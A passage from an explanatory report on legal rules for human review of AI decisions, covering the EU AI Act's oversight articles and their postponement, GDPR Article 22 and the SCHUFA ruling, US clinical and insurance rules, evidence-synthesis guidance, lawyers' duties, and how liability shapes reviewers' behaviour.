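- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
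- stop the system safely.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The automation bias requirement is weak, because people can know that the AI may be wrong and still miss its errors, as the EduPanel reviewers did. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The requirement on interpretation also covers only what the output means. A provider can explain a risk score of 0.8, but someone still has to decide what should happen to the person given that score.

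Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. That covers competence and authority, two of Kasneci and Kasneci's five conditions for real oversight. The other three are enough time, access to the original evidence and protection from punishment. "Support" could include the first two, but the article doesn't specify this, and it doesn't mention the third. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a hospital gave radiologists 90 seconds per report, a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as the necessary support.

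The original 2024 text of Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Such reports could help developers find faults that are too rare for one hospital to recognise. Deployers of many of these systems must also tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

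Both articles impose duties on organisations rather than on the individual reviewer. National authorities can penalise providers and deployers that break the rules, but neither article specifies who compensates a person harmed by a failed review. That person would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on negligence.

### Why these duties don't apply yet

As of December 2026, neither article applies. The rules were due to cover high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

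| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market and unchanged |

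Under the exemption for existing systems, a recruitment tool that a company sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay outside both articles indefinitely if its design never changed significantly.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so standards could turn a phrase such as "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had by then published only one standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

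A related duty in the AI Act, on AI literacy, has already applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In 2026, lawmakers changed it to require only measures that support the development of AI literacy, because they thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones.

In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to carry out this oversight or who the person in the loop is. The second complaint is only partly fair, because Article 26 requires the deployer to choose the person and lists the qualities that person needs. The first is stronger, although the amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which could supply some of the missing detail.

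Requiring reviewers to be competent, trained and authorised does not ensure that they do the review themselves. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the grading.

### Two people for one match

The AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes using AI to match a face on camera to a name. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both reviewers are gates, because the deployer can't act on a match until both confirm it.

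The second reviewer probably adds less than the word "separately" may suggest. Both reviewers look at the same two faces and know that the system has matched them, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. The article doesn't require either of them to compare the faces with other candidates before seeing the system's choice.

EU or national law can also waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Under the original text of Article 26, police who search for a face in recorded footage still may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

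### When a human step counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what the human who intervenes must examine.

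Because of the word "solely", the article does not cover decisions that a human really makes, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. The CJEU considered how much that person has to contribute in a German credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

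The German court that referred the case pointed out that if only the bank made a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) agreed that this reading would leave people unprotected. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

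So a score can still fall under Article 22 even if a person is involved between the score and the refusal. Under the ruling, the company that produces the score also can't avoid the article by leaving the final decision to its customer.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, but an organisation can measure how much its staff rely on a score. A bank could take closed loan files, randomly assign them high or low scores, and ask staff to decide each one again. If staff refused 95% of the files with low scores but only 10% of similar files with high scores, the score would be determining most of the decisions.

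When a model is very accurate, a reviewer who sees only the same information often does best by accepting nearly all of its outputs. A bank that followed this policy might make fewer errors, but its staff would be drawing strongly on the model, so under the test the bank or the scoring company would need one of the three exceptions. Article 22 protects people from decisions made by a machine alone, even when those decisions are correct, which fits the purpose of respecting dignity better than the purpose of catching errors.

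If a decision breaks the GDPR, the person harmed can claim compensation from the organisation responsible for the data processing. The claim is not normally against the individual reviewer, such as a loan officer who followed an AI system's score.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a wider package of digital reforms. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft of the compromise between member states dropped this proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament were still to come the next day, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

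### American rules for clinicians

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA publishes guidance on how it applies the exemption.

This condition requires the software to make review possible, but it doesn't require a clinician to carry out the review, and it doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a tool that drafts X-ray reports can't avoid regulation by showing its reasoning, however carefully the radiologist reads the draft.

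California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

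The law specifies what evidence must be reviewed as well as who must review it. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary would not meet this requirement, because a summary is not the patient's history. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, so an inspector would still have to check whether the physician had enough time to read the files.

### Authors who answer for an AI-assisted review

Professional bodies can write narrower rules than laws because they know what their members do. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence together set standards for systematic reviews in health, social policy and the environment. In November 2025 they issued a joint statement, by Flemyng and colleagues, that makes review authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of their reviews. This includes the decision to use AI and how that decision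 affects the result.

Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their work. They have to explain why the tool is sound and suits this review, and they may need to pilot it on their own material. The statement includes a template for doing this in the protocol, the plan researchers write before they start.

Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as which studies to include, how biased a study is or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar. For each declared use, they should report:

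- the tool's name and version, and when they used it
- which parts of the review it affected
- the evidence that it works well enough, including how they validated it
- any financial or other interest they have in it
- its limitations and how these could affect the review
- any steps they took to verify its output.

These rules could have helped with the pancreatic cancer review, where an improvised AI stage missed most of the relevant articles. A team following the statement would have had to justify using the tool that way, and a pilot on articles with known answers would probably have exposed the problem.

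The statement leaves the level of checking to review authors, who must report how they verified the output. It sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require a particular number of people to read what the AI rejects. Flemyng and colleagues recommend deciding how much error to tolerate based on the review's purpose, and say that a framework to guide these choices is in preparation. A fixed threshold would be easier to enforce, but one that suits a quick summary of a new field may be too low for a review used to decide whether patients receive a drug.

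Responsibility also falls on the people who know least about how the tool works. The statement calls on developers to publish how their tools work, how they were tested and where they fail, but it cannot compel them to do so. Authors who can't get this information can test the tool themselves or choose not to use it. The organisations can enforce their policy most directly through their own journals, since authors who want to publish there must follow it.

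### Lawyers and consultants who sign

Lawyers face a clearer personal duty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when the court asked about them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have since penalised many others for similar mistakes.

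The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and candour, to their use of generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A list of possible search terms may need little checking, but a lawyer must check that every case cited in a filing exists and supports the argument.

Personal liability is easier to justify here than in the pneumothorax example. The lawyer controls the filing, can look up each case, usually in minutes, and can remove any that doesn't exist. A fine would be harder to justify if the firm had given the lawyer a day to check an AI summary of 50,000 documents and the lawyer didn't notice that it had left one out.

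A consulting firm's contract can determine who pays for errors in its work. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used generative AI. The client got the refund without having to establish which employee should have checked the references.

### What the threat of a lawsuit encourages

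Legal rules also affect how reviewers behave before anything goes wrong. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too.

This gives a radiologist a reason to accept an AI's alarms even when she thinks they are wrong. If she overrules a correct alarm, the software's record becomes evidence against her, whereas accepting a false one may lead to an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in a lawsuit. With a system like the one in Chicago, where most alarms were unwanted, accepting every alarm could create a lot of unnecessary work.

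The threat of blame gives a radiologist less reason to search for problems when the AI finds nothing. If she agrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong, she can point out that the software missed the problem too. Yet an independent reader adds the most by finding what the AI overlooked.

These predictions about radiologists are based on the judgments of people who read short descriptions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and receive instructions from a judge, and many claims settle before trial. The experiment also concerned missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm that led to a harmful operation.

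A hospital could reduce the pressure by recording why a radiologist rejected an alarm. A note such as "Skin fold, not pneumothorax" gives her a defence that an override without a reason does not. But requiring a written reason only for rejections may discourage them, as extra work seems to have done in the crowd-worker experiment. Asking for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects the alarm would avoid that bias, but would take some time.

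### Saying what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues argue that the usual legal response to a flawed algorithm is to add a person without planning how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists in human-factors research of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, pairing a person with a machine creates problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias. The pair therefore does not simply combine the strengths of both, although the lists give that impression.

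They cite Green's count of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in or oversight of algorithmic decisions. They also show that liability rules can encourage an organisation to keep a person in the process or to remove one, and that a human step can shield a decision from legal challenge. The word "solely" in the GDPR could have shielded decisions this way if the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument.

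They propose that lawmakers regulate the person and the machine as one system, first stating the human's role and then setting rules for the technology, the reviewer's working conditions and the organisation. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have done this better, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

The table compares the rules by how far they specify the job.

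| Rule | Who reviews | What the review must include | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applied) | Qualified people chosen by the deployer | Monitoring, with the ability to interpret, override and stop | Provider and deployer |
| AI Act on biometric matches (not yet applied) | Two qualified people | Separate confirmation before any action | Provider and deployer |
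| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation | Not specified | The organisation |
| California's insurance law | A physician or other competent clinician | The treating clinician's advice, the patient's history and circumstances | The insurer |
| Joint statement on evidence synthesis | The authors | Justification of the tool and a report of any checks | The authors |
| Rule 11 for US federal courts | The lawyer who signs | A reasonable inquiry | The lawyer and usually the firm |

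The criticism applies only partly to the final AI Act. Article 14 states that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the human is there mainly to correct errors and step in when the system fails. But an organisation could give its overseers every ability the article lists and never find out whether their oversight reduces those risks.

There is a good argument for leaving the details out of the Act. The same articles cover exam grading, hiring and medical devices, and no single procedure would suit them all. A procedure could also become outdated as models improve. Standards and guidelines are easier to revise than legislation, but they have to be written before they can help.

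A detailed task can also become a formality. An insurance doctor could open all three kinds of evidence California requires, glance at them and approve the denial. Regulators should therefore ask for results as well as procedures. For example, if a deployer relies on reviewers to catch errors, guidelines under the AI Act could ask it to run planted-error audits and report the catch rate, the false override rate and the time available for each case. The evidence-synthesis statement comes closest to this approach, because authors have to justify their tool with evidence. But the evidence is mainly about the tool, and authors don't have to test how well they catch its mistakes.
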